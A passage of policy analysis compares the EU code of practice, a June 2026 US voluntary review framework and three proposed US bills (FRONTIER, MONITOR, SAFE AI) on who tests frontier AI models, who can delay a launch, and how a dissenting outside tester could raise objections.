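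The government could also do the testing itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five leading developers, so government testing could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. It also warns that a requirement to test every model is limited by CAISI's capacity to keep up with releases. Hiring would be difficult because the US government has recently lost biosecurity experts. Government testers also answer to politicians, who may want a launch to go ahead.

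### What the rules require now

Of the five sets of rules below, only the European code and the US voluntary framework are in effect.

| Rules | Who tests | Who could delay a launch | How a dissenting tester could reach them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The company and independent outside testers | The European Commission | By reporting a suspected breach to the AI Office |
| US framework of June 2026 | The government, if the company agrees | The Commerce Department, in practice | Directly for a government tester, informally for others |
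| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Licensed private organisations | The Commerce Secretary | Through the organisation's report |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Independent organisations | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Probably through the organisation's findings |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary | Directly for a government evaluator, informally for others |

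**The EU code.** Companies choose whether to sign the code, but the AI Act's duties apply either way. Hurel and colleagues quote the signatories' promise to give independent testers "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Charnock and colleagues read the code as requiring at least AL1, including versions of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most tests, but it doesn't define "appropriate" access, so companies can argue for less.

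These promises help a tester find a problem but don't give the tester a right to publish it. A tester who suspected a breach of the AI Act could report it through the AI Office's tool, and the Act allows the Commission to restrict or withdraw a model. But the company doesn't need the Commission's approval to launch, so it could release the model before anyone had read the report.

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily submit their most advanced models for a 30-day review (Bloomberg Government, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A company could decline, but it would still have reason to take an official's objection seriously, because a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to disable two models that same month.

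A government scientist who objected during a review would thus have a realistic chance of delaying a launch. A virologist hired by the company would have to find that scientist and might break an NDA by speaking to them. This could change soon. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the White House's SI Force has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. It is unclear whether those auditors will be able to take a disagreement to the government or the public.

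Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the **FRONTIER Act** in July 2026, and Trahan has since revised it. Under the bill, federally licensed private organisations would assess how the largest developers manage catastrophic risks. The July version gives these organisations a useful incentive to put their objections in writing. An organisation could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it showed that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

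The reports would go to the government through a secure channel, and state attorneys general could request them too. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong essay, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a model. A virologist working as the organisation's subcontractor could raise an objection with the Secretary through these reports, but only if the organisation included it. The July version also excludes risks from information publicly accessible in a similar form, much as California's SB 53 does.

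Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the **MONITOR Act** on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. In September, he had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies who could evaluate and report risks (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as a full licensing system, in which independent organisations do the testing and a company can't release an advanced model without approval.

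Requiring a regulator's approval before launch would help a dissenting tester considerably. The launch would wait until the regulator said yes, whereas under the other rules someone has to step in to stop it. An official who had read a serious objection would have to decide whether to approve the model anyway. But safe models would have to wait too, and a short-staffed regulator could delay them for a long time.

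Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and later a discussion draft. Maloy said the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the public or the companies' own staff could use them. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

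This would be the shortest route for a government evaluator, who would work for the same government as the person who could stop the launch. A virologist hired by the company could at least raise a concern with an on-site evaluator, though the NDA might still be an obstacle. But the public might learn no more than it does now, because government evaluators could still keep their findings private.

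The Secretary's emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues report that most of the other measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of it would apply only from July 2028.
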